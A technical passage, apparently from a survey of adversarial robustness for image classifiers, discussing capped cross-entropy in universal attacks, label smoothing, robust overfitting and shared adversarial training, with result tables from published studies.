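| Liang and colleagues, 2023, CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Liang and colleagues, 2023, ImageNet-100 | 4.61 | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, ImageNet | 9 | 0.00012 | 13 |
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 | 10 | 0.000045 | 14 |

Under the 0-1 loss, the rate would be 1. A cap of $\log 2$ would achieve the same rate among errors, but it would also cap the loss of every other input for which the model gives the true class a probability below one half, and many of those inputs would still be classified correctly.

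A cap cannot correct the attack's choice between perturbations whose losses are below the cap. In the counterexample of Robey and colleagues, both perturbations have losses under $\log 10$, so with a cap of $\log 10$ or more, the attacker still chooses the one that fails to cause a misclassification. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a three-class example with a linear classifier in which the same holds for a cap of $\log 3$ or more.

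### What a capped mean guarantees

Without a cap, a mean loss above $\log K$ guarantees only that the model misclassifies at least one input. With a cap above $\log K$, the mean gives a minimum share. Let $m$ be the mean capped loss and $q$ the share of inputs that the attack fools. Each fooled input contributes at most $\kappa$, and each correctly classified input at most $\log K$, so

$$m \;\le\; q\,\kappa + (1-q)\log K \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad q \;\ge\; \frac{m - \log K}{\kappa - \log K}$$

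On ImageNet with a cap of 9, a mean loss of 8 guarantees that the attack fools at least 52% of the inputs. With a cap of 20, the same mean would guarantee only 8%. As the cap rises, the guaranteed share falls towards zero.

The guarantee is often weak. Under a cap of 9, option B has a mean of exactly $\log 10$ (about 2.30), so the formula gives zero even though the attack fools all ten images. The formula gives no guarantee for caps at or below $\log K$. For example, if every input reaches a cap of 1.61, we know only that each true class has a probability of at most 0.2.

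Low caps are more useful for an upper bound on $q$, the fraction of inputs the attack fools. Every fooled input has a loss of at least $\log 2$, even after capping if the cap is at least $\log 2$, so $q \le m/\log 2$. Option A has a mean of 0.41 under the cap of 1.61, so the attack fools at most 59% of the images, or five of the ten. The uncapped mean of 4.23 is too large to give a useful bound. Both bounds apply only to the inputs used to measure $m$, and they assume labels that put all the probability on the true class. An exact count is better than either bound, since the model's predictions are available anyway, but the bounds show how the capped objective relates to the number of errors.

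### Does a cap make universal attacks stronger?

Shafahi and colleagues tested different values of the cap $\beta$ by using PGD to compute universal perturbations for Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier. They ran each experiment on five random subsets of the training images, then measured the classifier's accuracy on the whole validation set with the perturbations added. The attack was more successful with $\beta = 9$ than with no cap.

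Repeating the experiment over five subsets guards against a lucky choice of training images, and the validation set tests the perturbations on images not used to compute them. But the experiment covers only one network, trained without any defence. A single pattern may fool such a network on most images, in which case the images compete little over the perturbation and a cap has little to improve. A cap could help more on a robust model, and the best cap could be different.

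Their full attack reduced the accuracy of Inception-V3 from 78% to 20.1% and that of ResNet-V1 152 from 76.8% to 16.4%. A capped attack can therefore be strong, but these results don't separate the effect of the cap from that of the optimiser.

Later universal attacks kept the cap, including Liu and colleagues' stochastic gradient aggregation, which changes how the attack combines gradients from different images. The usual method takes the sign of the gradient after each small batch, which discards the gradient's size. If one pixel's gradient is 0.70 in the first batch and −0.01 in the second, the two steps cancel, even though the first gradient is 70 times larger. Liu and colleagues instead take a series of trial steps on small batches, add up the raw gradients, and make one real step using the sign of the sum.

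Their small batches contained as few as one image for AlexNet, two for GoogLeNet and ten for the other networks. An image alone in its batch doesn't compete with others for influence over the perturbation until the method sums the gradients. The cap still works at that step, because an image whose loss exceeds the cap adds zero to the sum.

Both methods used capped cross-entropy, so comparing them measures the effect of aggregation. Aggregation raised the share of changed predictions for each network on which a perturbation was computed. The average over five networks rose from 62.05% to 68.17% for perturbations computed on VGG16, and from 56.38% to 61.71% for those computed on AlexNet. With only 500 training images, the average success rate on the network under attack rose from 62.98% to 78.60%.

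*A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (2025) also bounds each image's loss, but uses a different loss, based on the margin. Its universal attack estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. The loss has a floor of $-\kappa$, so the attack gains nothing more from an image once the model is wrong by that amount.

However, an attack on an undefended network can be strong without a cap. The dynamic maximin attack of Zhang and colleagues uses the plain average of the losses as its objective. Before each update, it adjusts both the images and a temporary copy of the model to make the correct predictions more confident, then searches for a perturbation that overcomes them. On five standard ImageNet networks, it changed an average of 95.92% of predictions, compared with 94.98% for gradient aggregation. The two attacks differ in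 too many ways for this result to be evidence against the cap, but a universal attack can evidently avoid poor solutions in other ways.

### Capping the loss in a constrained solver

PWCF attacks a single image, so it must balance the loss against the limits on the perturbation rather than one image against another. Unlike PGD, PWCF lets the perturbation exceed the limits temporarily while it tries to raise the loss and reduce the violation together. An unbounded loss can always be increased further, and Liang and colleagues observed that the solver may keep increasing it instead of returning to the permitted region.

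They illustrated the effect of the cap on one CIFAR-10 image, limiting the perturbation's Euclidean length. With a cap, the solver found a permitted and successful perturbation within a few iterations, whereas without one it progressed slowly towards a permitted perturbation. They saw the same contrast when they capped a margin loss just above the value at which the prediction changes.

Results over whole test sets are less favourable to capped cross-entropy. The next table shows robust accuracy under PWCF's attacks, as reported in the two versions of the work. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The ℓ1 limit restricts the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, the ℓ2 limit restricts the Euclidean length of the overall change, and the ℓ∞ limit restricts the largest change to any pixel.

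| Data set and limit | Accuracy without attack | Cross-entropy capped at 10 (2022) | Cross-entropy capped at $\log K$ (2023) | Capped margin loss (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 73.3% | 28.6% | 17.9% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 94.6% | 81.8% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 90.8% | 73.6% | 88.7% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ2 | 75.0% | 42.8% | 42.5% | 43.5% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ | 75.0% | 56.6% | 73.9% | 47.7% |

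Under the ℓ∞ limit, the 2023 attack with capped cross-entropy barely worked. Lowering the cap to $\log K$ coincided with a stronger ℓ1 attack, much weaker ℓ∞ attacks and almost no change for ℓ2. The cap may not explain these differences, because the solver changed too. For instance, the 2023 version chooses among ten random starting points and treats the allowed range of pixel values differently.

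Liang and colleagues suspect that the solver has trouble balancing the gradient of cross-entropy against the constraint violation, because the gradient grows as the loss rises while the violation stays the same size or shrinks. A cap stops this growth once the loss reaches $\kappa$, but not below it. Cross-entropy can still work in other attacks, since a PGD-based attack with this loss reduced accuracy to 69.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.8% on ImageNet-100 under the same ℓ∞ limits. The cap in PWCF therefore addresses one effect of a poorly scaled objective, and its value there is only indirect evidence about attacks on many images.

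### Where a capped attack fails

When the loss on every input in the group exceeds the cap, the gradient is zero and the attack stops. This is harmless if the cap is at least $\log K$, because the model already misclassifies every input in the group. A universal attack also moves on to another mini-batch, which may contain inputs whose loss is below the cap. With a cap lower than $\log K$, the attack can stop while the model still classifies some inputs correctly.

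A cap causes the most trouble at the start of training. An untrained ten-class network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so every loss is near 2.30. With a cap of 1.61, the capped loss has zero gradient for every input, and the perturbation stays at its random starting point. The model then trains on randomly perturbed inputs until it begins to assign probabilities above 0.2 to the true classes. This can take longer with 200 classes, since the initial probability is about 0.005. Starting from a trained model avoids the problem, as does beginning training with a cap above $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Logging the share of inputs whose loss exceeds the cap reveals the problem.

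The gradient can become small before every input reaches the cap. If nine of ten inputs are above it, only the tenth contributes to the gradient, but the mean still divides by ten. PGD takes a full step regardless because it uses only the gradient's sign, while plain gradient ascent slows down. Shafahi and colleagues found that PGD produced much stronger universal attacks on CIFAR-10, leaving 13.79% accuracy compared with 42.56% for plain gradient ascent. They did not link this gap to the cap, and adding momentum to plain gradient ascent also closed it.

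The full step follows only the inputs below the cap, so it may undo the attack on those above it. An image that the attack fooled earlier can drift back towards the correct answer, and the attack doesn't correct for this until the loss on that image falls below the cap again. A higher cap leaves a larger margin for this drift. Suppose that an image's loss is at the cap and a single rival class holds all of the remaining probability. The rival's logit then leads the true class's by 1.4 at a cap of 1.61, by 2.2 at $\log 10$, and by 9.0 at 9. A step that reduces the lead by 2 makes the prediction correct at the first cap but leaves it wrong at the other two.

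The main argument for a higher cap is that a larger lead makes later steps less likely to undo the errors. It may also help a universal perturbation fool unseen images, which respond to it somewhat differently. A shared perturbation only has to work on its own group of images, so it needs a smaller lead, and a lower cap lets it move on to the remaining images sooner. That would fit the published caps of 9 for universal attacks on ImageNet and 1.61 for shared adversarial training, though neither paper gives this reason.

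A sensible way to choose the cap is to start at $\log K$, try one value below it and one a few units above, and compare how many inputs are fooled on data the attack has not used. Mean capped losses can't be compared across caps, because a higher cap allows a higher mean even when the errors are the same. It also helps to keep the perturbation that has fooled the most inputs so far, since drift can make later ones worse.

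A cap helps least with inputs that the model classifies correctly with high confidence. It removes inputs whose loss exceeds it but doesn't change the weights of the others. Under a cap of 1.61, an input just below the cap has a probability of about 0.2 for the correct class and a weight of 0.8, while an input with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01. This ratio of 80 to 1 is hardly better than the 99 to 1 between a fooled input and a confidently correct one without a cap. The fooled input at 0.2 also keeps its full influence if the perturbation is too small to raise its loss any further.

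Rounding errors make the hardest inputs even harder to attack. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) identifies rounding errors in the gradient as a basic cause of failed gradient attacks, and finds that their relative size depends on the gap between the two highest logits. With a gap of 20, for example, the true class has a probability of about $1 - 2\times10^{-9}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, so the true class's part of the gradient, $p_y - 1$, becomes zero. The loss on such an input is almost zero, far below any cap, so capping changes neither its loss nor its gradient.

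## Softening the labels

A cap limits what the attacker can gain from an input that the model already gets wrong, but it doesn't change the small weight of an input that the model gets right with high confidence. Label smoothing works on that confidence. During training, it replaces the one-hot label with a target that gives the true class a little less than 1 and every other class a little more than 0. With a smoothing factor $\alpha$, the target for class $k$ is

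$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,[k=y] + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the other nine gets 0.01. The smoothed cross-entropy is

$$L_{LS} = -\sum_{k} q_k \log p_k = -\Big(1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{K}\Big)\log p_y \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k\neq y}\log p_k$$

### Why smoothing does not bound the loss

Ordinary cross-entropy goes to infinity only when the probability of the true class goes to zero. The smoothed loss goes to infinity when the probability of any class does, because every logarithm in the sum has a positive coefficient. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrite it using the true class's lead over each other class, $M_k = z_y - z_k$:

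$$L_{LS} = \log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y} e^{-M_k}\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k\neq y} M_k$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the leads grow. The second term rises with them. Suppose that the true class leads all nine others by the same gap, with $\alpha = 0.1$:

| Gap | Ordinary cross-entropy | Smoothed cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 4.51 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
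| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.00000002 | 1.80 |

All four predictions are correct, yet the smoothed loss is higher at a gap of 20 than at a gap of 2.

Smoothing hardly slows the growth of the loss on errors. If one wrong class pulls ahead while the other nine stay level, each further unit of its lead adds about 0.99 to the smoothed loss, compared with 1 for ordinary cross-entropy. An attacker maximising the smoothed loss could still raise it through a few extreme errors.

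### The finite best gap

Smoothing helps indirectly, by changing the model that the attacker faces. The derivative of the smoothed loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - q_k$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets. The best gap between the true class and the others is then

$$\log\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K} = \log\Big(1+\frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big),$$

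which is $\log 91 \approx 4.51$ for ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$. With one-hot labels there is no best gap, because a wider one always lowers the loss.

Fu and colleagues report the approximate range of the logits in networks trained with different smoothing factors. The widths of these ranges are close to what the formula gives for ten classes, the number in CIFAR-10, which they used for their main tests:

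| α | Best gap by the formula | Measured range of logits | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.3 | 3.19 | −0.40 to 3.0 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

If an attack on the model with $\alpha = 0.1$ produces a mirrored error, in which a wrong class has a probability of 0.91 and the true class has 0.01, the ordinary cross-entropy is 4.6, compared with about 20 for a mirrored error in a model with a gap of 20. In the example of ten images, two errors with a loss of 4.6 each and eight correct answers with a probability of 0.91 each give a mean loss of 1.00, well below the 2.30 that the attacker gets by fooling all ten mildly. The concentrated attack would need at least five such errors to score higher. The model thus has much the same effect as a cap of 4.6, even though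 the attack loss is unchanged.

The weights in the attack's gradient also become more even. A correct prediction at 0.91 has a weight of 0.09 and the mirrored error has a weight of 0.99, a ratio of 11 to 1. At a gap of 20, a correct prediction has a weight of only about $2\times10^{-8}$. Smoothing therefore raises the weights that a cap does not change, at least where the logits of different images respond equally strongly to the pixels.

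Smoothed labels tend to limit the gap between logits but do not guarantee a limit. The best gap minimises the loss on the training inputs, and nothing in the network prevents a wider gap on another input. An attacker searches for unusual inputs and may well find one on which a wrong class leads by 10 or 15, and the ordinary cross-entropy grows with that lead. Training on perturbed inputs with smoothed labels discourages such errors, but only for perturbations like those the training attack finds.

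The effect also weakens as the number of classes grows, because each wrong class gets a smaller share of $\alpha$. With 1,000 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the best gap is 9.1 and a mirrored error has a loss of 9.2, about the same as the cap of 9 that *Universal Adversarial Training* used on ImageNet. More smoothing can't bring that loss down to 4.6 on ImageNet, because it is still $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$ even as $\alpha$ approaches 1, where the target gives every class the same probability.

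### Soft targets inside the attack loss

Mummadi and colleagues used label smoothing together with their cap of 1.61 in all their experiments. Their main results don't include a comparison with one-hot labels, so it's unclear how much of the robustness came from each of the soft targets, the cap and sharing the perturbation.

If the attack loss is also computed from soft targets, the same cap takes effect at a different true-class probability. With one-hot labels, a cap of 1.61 takes effect when the probability of the true class falls to 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, it takes effect at about 0.26, assuming one rival class gains the probability that the true class loses and the other eight stay at 0.01. A larger smoothing factor would widen this small difference.

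More seriously, a loss above $\log K$ no longer guarantees an error, and a very confident correct prediction can exceed the cap. At a gap of 20 the smoothed loss is 1.80, so an attack with a cap of 1.61 would get no gradient from the image, even though the model classifies it correctly. Models trained with smoothing seldom reach such a gap, but a model trained on one-hot labels and then fine-tuned with smoothing can start with one that large.

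Even without a cap, the gradient can point the wrong way for an attacker. The derivative with respect to the true class's logit is $p_y - 0.91$. For an image that the model classifies correctly with a probability of 0.99, this is +0.08, so an attacker climbing the smoothed loss would raise the true class's logit. With a shared perturbation, such an image would push the perturbation towards changes that strengthen its own correct classification. An image whose probabilities match the targets exactly would contribute no gradient.

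One can avoid these problems by using one-hot labels to compute the perturbation and soft labels only to update the weights. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) does so in an experiment on CIFAR-10 with additional images labelled by a classifier. Only the labels of these additional images were smoothed, to compensate for the classifier's mistakes. Smoothing reduced robust accuracy, and the reduction had no clear relation to the amount of smoothing.

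### Smoothing as a substitute for adversarial training

Adversarial training is slow, while label smoothing adds almost no computation. Goibert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, reported that smoothing improved robustness to several attacks without any adversarial examples in training. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, asked whether smoothing could replace adversarial training.

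They started from an approximation. If the logits change linearly with the pixels, the smallest change per pixel that makes class $j$ overtake the true class $y$ is

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j \rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the logit gap, and the denominator measures how fast an attacker can close it. Smoothing shrinks the numerator, which on its own makes the model easier to fool. When the gap falls from 20 to 4.5, robustness improves only if the denominator falls by a factor of more than 4.4. Shafahi and colleagues found that both quantities had shrunk in adversarially trained models, the denominator much more than the numerator. They hoped that penalizing the gap would also shrink the denominator.

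They also tried logit squeezing, which adds a penalty on the size of the logits to the training loss:

$$\sum_{i} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \beta\,\lVert z \rVert_F$$

Here $\lVert z \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared logits in the mini-batch, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty (unrelated to the cap that other work calls $\beta$). Adding 100 to every logit leaves the smoothed loss unchanged but raises the squeezing penalty considerably. Like smoothing, squeezing discourages large logits but sets no limit on them.

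On MNIST, a model trained with smoothing alone ($\alpha = 0.2$) had 0% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Adding only random noise to the training images gave 11% to 12%, and combining the two gave 77%, compared with 93% for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. The results looked better on CIFAR-10, where a model trained with squeezing and noise had 52.30% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.84% for adversarial training. But with 1,000 steps its accuracy fell to 40.94%, and Shafahi and colleagues accept that it is less robust than the adversarially trained model against such a strong attack.

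Fu and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images with $\alpha = 0.9$, the value that did best against PGD, and compared it with an adversarially trained one:

| Attack | Accuracy, smoothing only | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 smaller steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD with automatic step sizes | 6.86% | 49.35% |
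| PGD with 20 diversified starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |
| PGD examples made on an undefended model | 8.15% | 85.15% |

The attacker computed the examples in the last row without using the smoothed model at all, so examples that fool this model are easy to find. Ordinary PGD misses them only because of gradient masking, which means that the model's own gradients lead the attack elsewhere.

Of the gradient's two factors, the response of the logits to the pixels is a more likely cause than the weights. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the target for the true class is 0.19, so a correct prediction at the target still has a large weight, 0.81. Fu and colleagues conclude that the attack gets stuck in poor local optima, which fits their finding that larger steps and different starting points helped the attacker most. They haven't found out why smoothing changes the model in this way.

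### Smoothing within adversarial training

Smoothing can't replace adversarial training because of gradient masking, but it could still be a useful addition. The best controlled evidence comes from Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD and a limit of $\varepsilon = 8$, and varied the smoothing factor while keeping the other settings fixed. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and RayS, which uses predicted labels instead of gradients.

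| α | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | ResNet-18, RayS | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.52% | 48.51% | 53.34% | 86.07% | 52.19% | 60.07% |
| 0.1 | 82.69% | 48.76% | 53.71% | 85.96% | 52.74% | 59.99% |
| 0.2 | 82.73% | 49.20% | 53.66% | 86.09% | 53.00% | 60.28% |
| 0.3 | 82.51% | 49.24% | 53.59% | 85.99% | 52.70% | 61.00% |
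| 0.4 | 82.39% | 48.83% | 53.40% | 86.19% | 52.71% | 60.64% |

Every smoothed model did better under AutoAttack than the unsmoothed model of the same type, by 0.25 to 0.81 percentage points, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The gain was largest at a smoothing factor of 0.2 or 0.3. A gain of 0.8 points is only 80 of the 10,000 test images, so each comparison is weak evidence on its own, but all eight showed a gain.

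The table also gives some evidence against the objection about masked gradients. If smoothing had only made gradient attacks less effective, the gain should have disappeared under RayS. Under RayS, the gain is smaller on ResNet-18 but positive in seven of the eight comparisons. Pang and colleagues found similar gains under PGD with 1,000 steps, but still recommend careful evaluation of any defence that uses smoothing, because smoothing can mask gradients.

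Label smoothing matters much less than some routine training settings. Raising the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.0001 to 0.0005 improved the AutoAttack accuracy of WRN-34-10 by almost 6 percentage points. The gain from smoothing also shrank when Pang and colleagues combined it with a smoother activation function in a larger network, WRN-34-20. There, a smoothing factor of 0.1 raised AutoAttack accuracy from 53.64% to 53.66%, and 0.2 lowered it to 53.39%. They suggest a factor of 0.1 to 0.2.

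In all these tests, each image had its own perturbation, so the images did not compete for a shared one. The tests suggest that modest smoothing is safe, but they don't measure its effect on attacks that concentrate on a few inputs.

### Robust overfitting

Softer labels may matter more late in training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) described robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy peaks and then declines while robust training accuracy keeps rising. The decline tends to begin soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate. In a CIFAR-10 run reported in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025), robust test accuracy peaked at 47.8% in epoch 108 and fell to 42.5% by the final epoch, 200.

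One-hot labels are a likely part of the problem, since the loss keeps falling as the model grows more confident on its training images. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, blame these overconfident targets and replace them with soft labels derived from the model itself. Better soft labels usually come from distillation, in which a second model, the teacher, supplies the target probabilities. Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same probability, whereas a teacher can rate "truck" as more probable than "frog" for a picture of a car.

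Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined distilled labels with averaging the model's weights during training. Across five data sets and several training methods, the combination raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points. The researchers checked for gradient masking with examples transferred from other models, the same test that revealed it in the smoothed network of Fu and colleagues. Because the reported gains are for both techniques together, they don't show how much the soft labels contributed alone.

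Wei and colleagues explain the benefit through features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help to tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the logit for "truck", which training with one-hot labels penalises. Once the loss is low, the model can reduce it further by relying less on wheels. To test this, they measured the similarity between the features used for different classes. On their scale, it fell from 25.6 at the peak to 9.0 at the end of training. In models trained with distillation, the similarity changed little between the peak and the end.

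They also proved a version of the claim for a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Above a certain perturbation size, adversarial training gives the shared features zero weight, although a positive weight would make correct answers under attack more likely. Label smoothing raises that threshold and, below the new one, gives the shared features more weight than training without smoothing does. Equal smoothing is the right choice in this model by construction, because every pair of classes shares a feature. In real data, some classes share little, such as cars and frogs, so the theorem supports using a good teacher better than it supports plain smoothing.

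A teacher can also make overfitting worse. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 models of each architecture, using six training methods, and looked for training images that all 60 misclassified under attack at their best epoch. They found 5,217 such images for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for the larger WRN-34-10. In a simplified two-layer network, they proved that a teacher that is confident about such images forces the student to memorise noise, because the student can't represent the features the teacher relies on. An uncertain teacher puts little pressure on the student to fit these images at all. A very robust teacher can therefore be bad for a small student, and Lee and Chung recommend choosing a teacher by how uncertain it is on these images.

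The same reasoning suggests that hard images need softer labels than easy ones. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that adversarially trained models fit hard images mainly by memorising their labels, and that removing those images late in training raised robust test accuracy. The right cut-off for removal is difficult to find, so they keep the images and make the smoothing factor proportional to each image's difficulty.

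*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reaches the opposite rule for whole classes. It compared a uniform smoothing factor of 0.2 with factors of 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. The uneven factors improved robust accuracy on the two hardest CIFAR-10 classes, which had been at 24.2% and 30.9%, and slightly raised the average. The two rules can be compatible, because a hard class still contains many typical images that a model can learn without memorising them. But when a single smoothing factor is chosen for its average effect, lower accuracy on particular classes can go unnoticed.

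## Two complete training procedures against universal perturbations

The two groups that proposed the cap also each built a complete defence. Mummadi and colleagues compute a new perturbation for each small group of images. Shafahi and colleagues keep a single perturbation throughout training and update it by one step per mini-batch.

### Shared adversarial training

Mummadi and colleagues start from a model trained in the ordinary way and fine-tune it. Each mini-batch has $d$ images, which they split into $d/s$ groups of $s$:

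```
for each mini-batch (x, y):
    split the d images into d/s groups of s
    delta = one random perturbation per group, within ±eps
    repeat K times:
        losses = cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y)    # one loss per image
        capped = minimum(losses, cap)
        g      = gradient of each group's mean(capped) with respect to its delta
        delta  = clip(delta + step * sign(g), -eps, +eps)
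    loss = sigma * mean(cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y))
         + (1 - sigma) * mean(cross_entropy(model(x), y))
    update the weights to lower the loss
```

The cap is 1.61, and all the losses use smoothed labels. The model minimises

$$\sigma\,\rho_{heap}^{(s)} + (1-\sigma)\,\rho_{exp},$$

where $\rho_{heap}^{(s)}$ is the average loss when every $s$ images share a perturbation ("heap" is the researchers' word for a group) and $\rho_{exp}$ is the average loss on clean images. The weight $\sigma$ sets the balance between robustness and clean accuracy.

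With $s = 1$, every image has its own perturbation and the procedure is standard adversarial training. With $s = 64$, a mini-batch of 128 images has only two perturbations. Sharing takes no extra time, because the attack computes a gradient for every image in either case and then averages the gradients within each group. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 189 seconds with or without sharing. Two earlier defences, which train on stored collections of universal perturbations, took 3,118 and 3,840 seconds and gave worse results.

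The main settings were:

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 200 classes | Cityscapes (street scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet20 | WRN-50-2 | FCN-8 |
| Mini-batch size | 128 | 128 | 5 |
| Group size $s$ | 1, 8, 64 | 1, 32 | 1, 5 |
| Perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ | 2 to 26 | 2 to 26 | 8 for $s=1$, 30 for $s=5$ |
| Weight $\sigma$ | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0.5 for $s=1$, 0.7 for $s=5$ |
| PGD steps | 4 of size $0.5\varepsilon$ | 5 of size $0.4\varepsilon$ | 5 of size $0.4\varepsilon$ |
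| Fine-tuning | 65 epochs | 30 epochs | 20 epochs |
| Initial learning rate | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The learning rate falls tenfold once in each case, after 50, 20 and 15 epochs respectively. In all three cases the PGD steps add up to $2\varepsilon$, so a pixel can reach any allowed value from any random start. Fine-tuning a trained model also avoids the zero gradients that a cap of 1.61 causes early in training.

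### Why larger groups give a tighter bound

Suppose that a mini-batch has four images. One allowed perturbation fools images 1 and 2, a second fools only image 3, and a third fools only image 4. The attacker's best result depends on the group size:

| Group size | Perturbations used | Images fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best one for each image | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | The first for images 1 and 2, the second for images 3 and 4 | 3 of 4 |
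| 4 | The first for all | 2 of 4 |

Whatever perturbation is best for a large group, the attacker could also use it on both halves of that group. Splitting the group therefore never lowers the attacker's score, and merging groups never raises it. The same argument applies to the final step, from a whole mini-batch to the full distribution of data, because the best universal perturbation is available for every mini-batch too. For any group size $s$ that can be doubled within the mini-batch,

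$$\rho_{uni} \;\le\; \rho_{heap}^{(2s)} \;\le\; \rho_{heap}^{(s)} \;\le\; \rho_{adv},$$

and the last two risks are equal when $s = 1$.

The bound stays above the universal risk because a shared perturbation can be fitted to the particular images in its group, which is easy when there are few of them. A CIFAR-10 perturbation has 3,072 adjustable values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), which leaves a lot of room to fit even a group of 64 images. Mummadi and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that groups larger than 64 brought diminishing returns.

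The chain assumes one loss throughout, whereas the procedure attacks with a capped loss and trains on an uncapped one. It still gives a useful guarantee. For any perturbation, cross-entropy is at least as large as capped cross-entropy. If the attack finds the best shared perturbations for the capped loss, and the labels are one-hot, then

$$\text{mean cross-entropy on the perturbed images} \;\ge\; \hat\rho_{heap}^{(s)} \;\ge\; \hat\rho_{uni} \;\ge\; \log 2 \times \text{worst universal error rate},$$

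where the hats mark risks computed with the capped loss. The last step holds because every error has a capped loss of at least $\log 2$ when the cap is 1.61. Lowering the perturbed part of the training loss therefore lowers a limit on the error rate that any universal perturbation can cause. Four or five PGD steps may not find the best perturbation, so in practice the limit is only approximate.

### Results of shared adversarial training

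Mummadi and colleagues report robustness as the smallest perturbation size, on the 0 to 255 scale, at which their universal attack raises the error rate to 75%. The undefended CIFAR-10 model had 93.25% clean accuracy and a robustness of 14.9. Training with $s = 64$, $\varepsilon = 14$ and $\sigma = 0.7$ gave 89.94% clean accuracy and a robustness of 44.1, nearly three times as high.

Most of that improvement doesn't depend on sharing. Their appendix lists 108 CIFAR-10 models, 36 for each group size. The next table gives the highest robustness among the models that reach a given clean accuracy:

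| Clean accuracy of at least | Standard ($s=1$) | $s=8$ | $s=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 28.1 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 91% | 32.9 | 32.6 | 38.1 |
| 90% | 33.6 | 36.6 | 39.1 |
| 89% | 42.1 | 39.8 | 44.1 |
| 85% | 46.1 | 45.1 | 51.1 |

The model with a robustness of 44.1 falls 0.06 points short of the 90% row. Groups of 64 do best in every row, exceeding standard adversarial training by 1.5 to 5.5 units. Groups of 8 show no consistent advantage, although their bound is tighter in theory.

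The individual values are noisy, and each evaluation used only 512 test images. At $s = 64$ and $\varepsilon = 14$, changing $\sigma$ from 0.7 to 0.5 lowers robustness from 44.1 to 37.6 while accuracy barely changes. For standard training with $\sigma = 0.5$, robustness rises from 55.8 to 93.3 and then falls to 63.8 as $\varepsilon$ increases from 18 to 26. The 93.3 probably reflects a failed attack, which makes a model look more robust than it is. The direction of the advantage is credible because it recurs in every row, but its size is uncertain.

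Mummadi and colleagues also attacked the CIFAR-10 models with the older method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which doesn't maximise a loss. Training with groups of 64 again did better than standard training, so the gain isn't specific to the kind of attack used in training.

On the 200-class ImageNet subset, the undefended model had 77.57% accuracy and a robustness of 8.4. Shared training with $s = 32$, $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\sigma = 1$ raised robustness to 25.6 but lowered accuracy to 72.74%. The nearest standard model had a robustness of 23.9 and 71.84% accuracy.

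| Clean accuracy of at least | Standard ($s=1$) | $s=32$ |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 17.9 | 19.7 |
| 72% | 20.2 | 25.6 |
| 70% | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| 66% | 28.9 | 30.1 |

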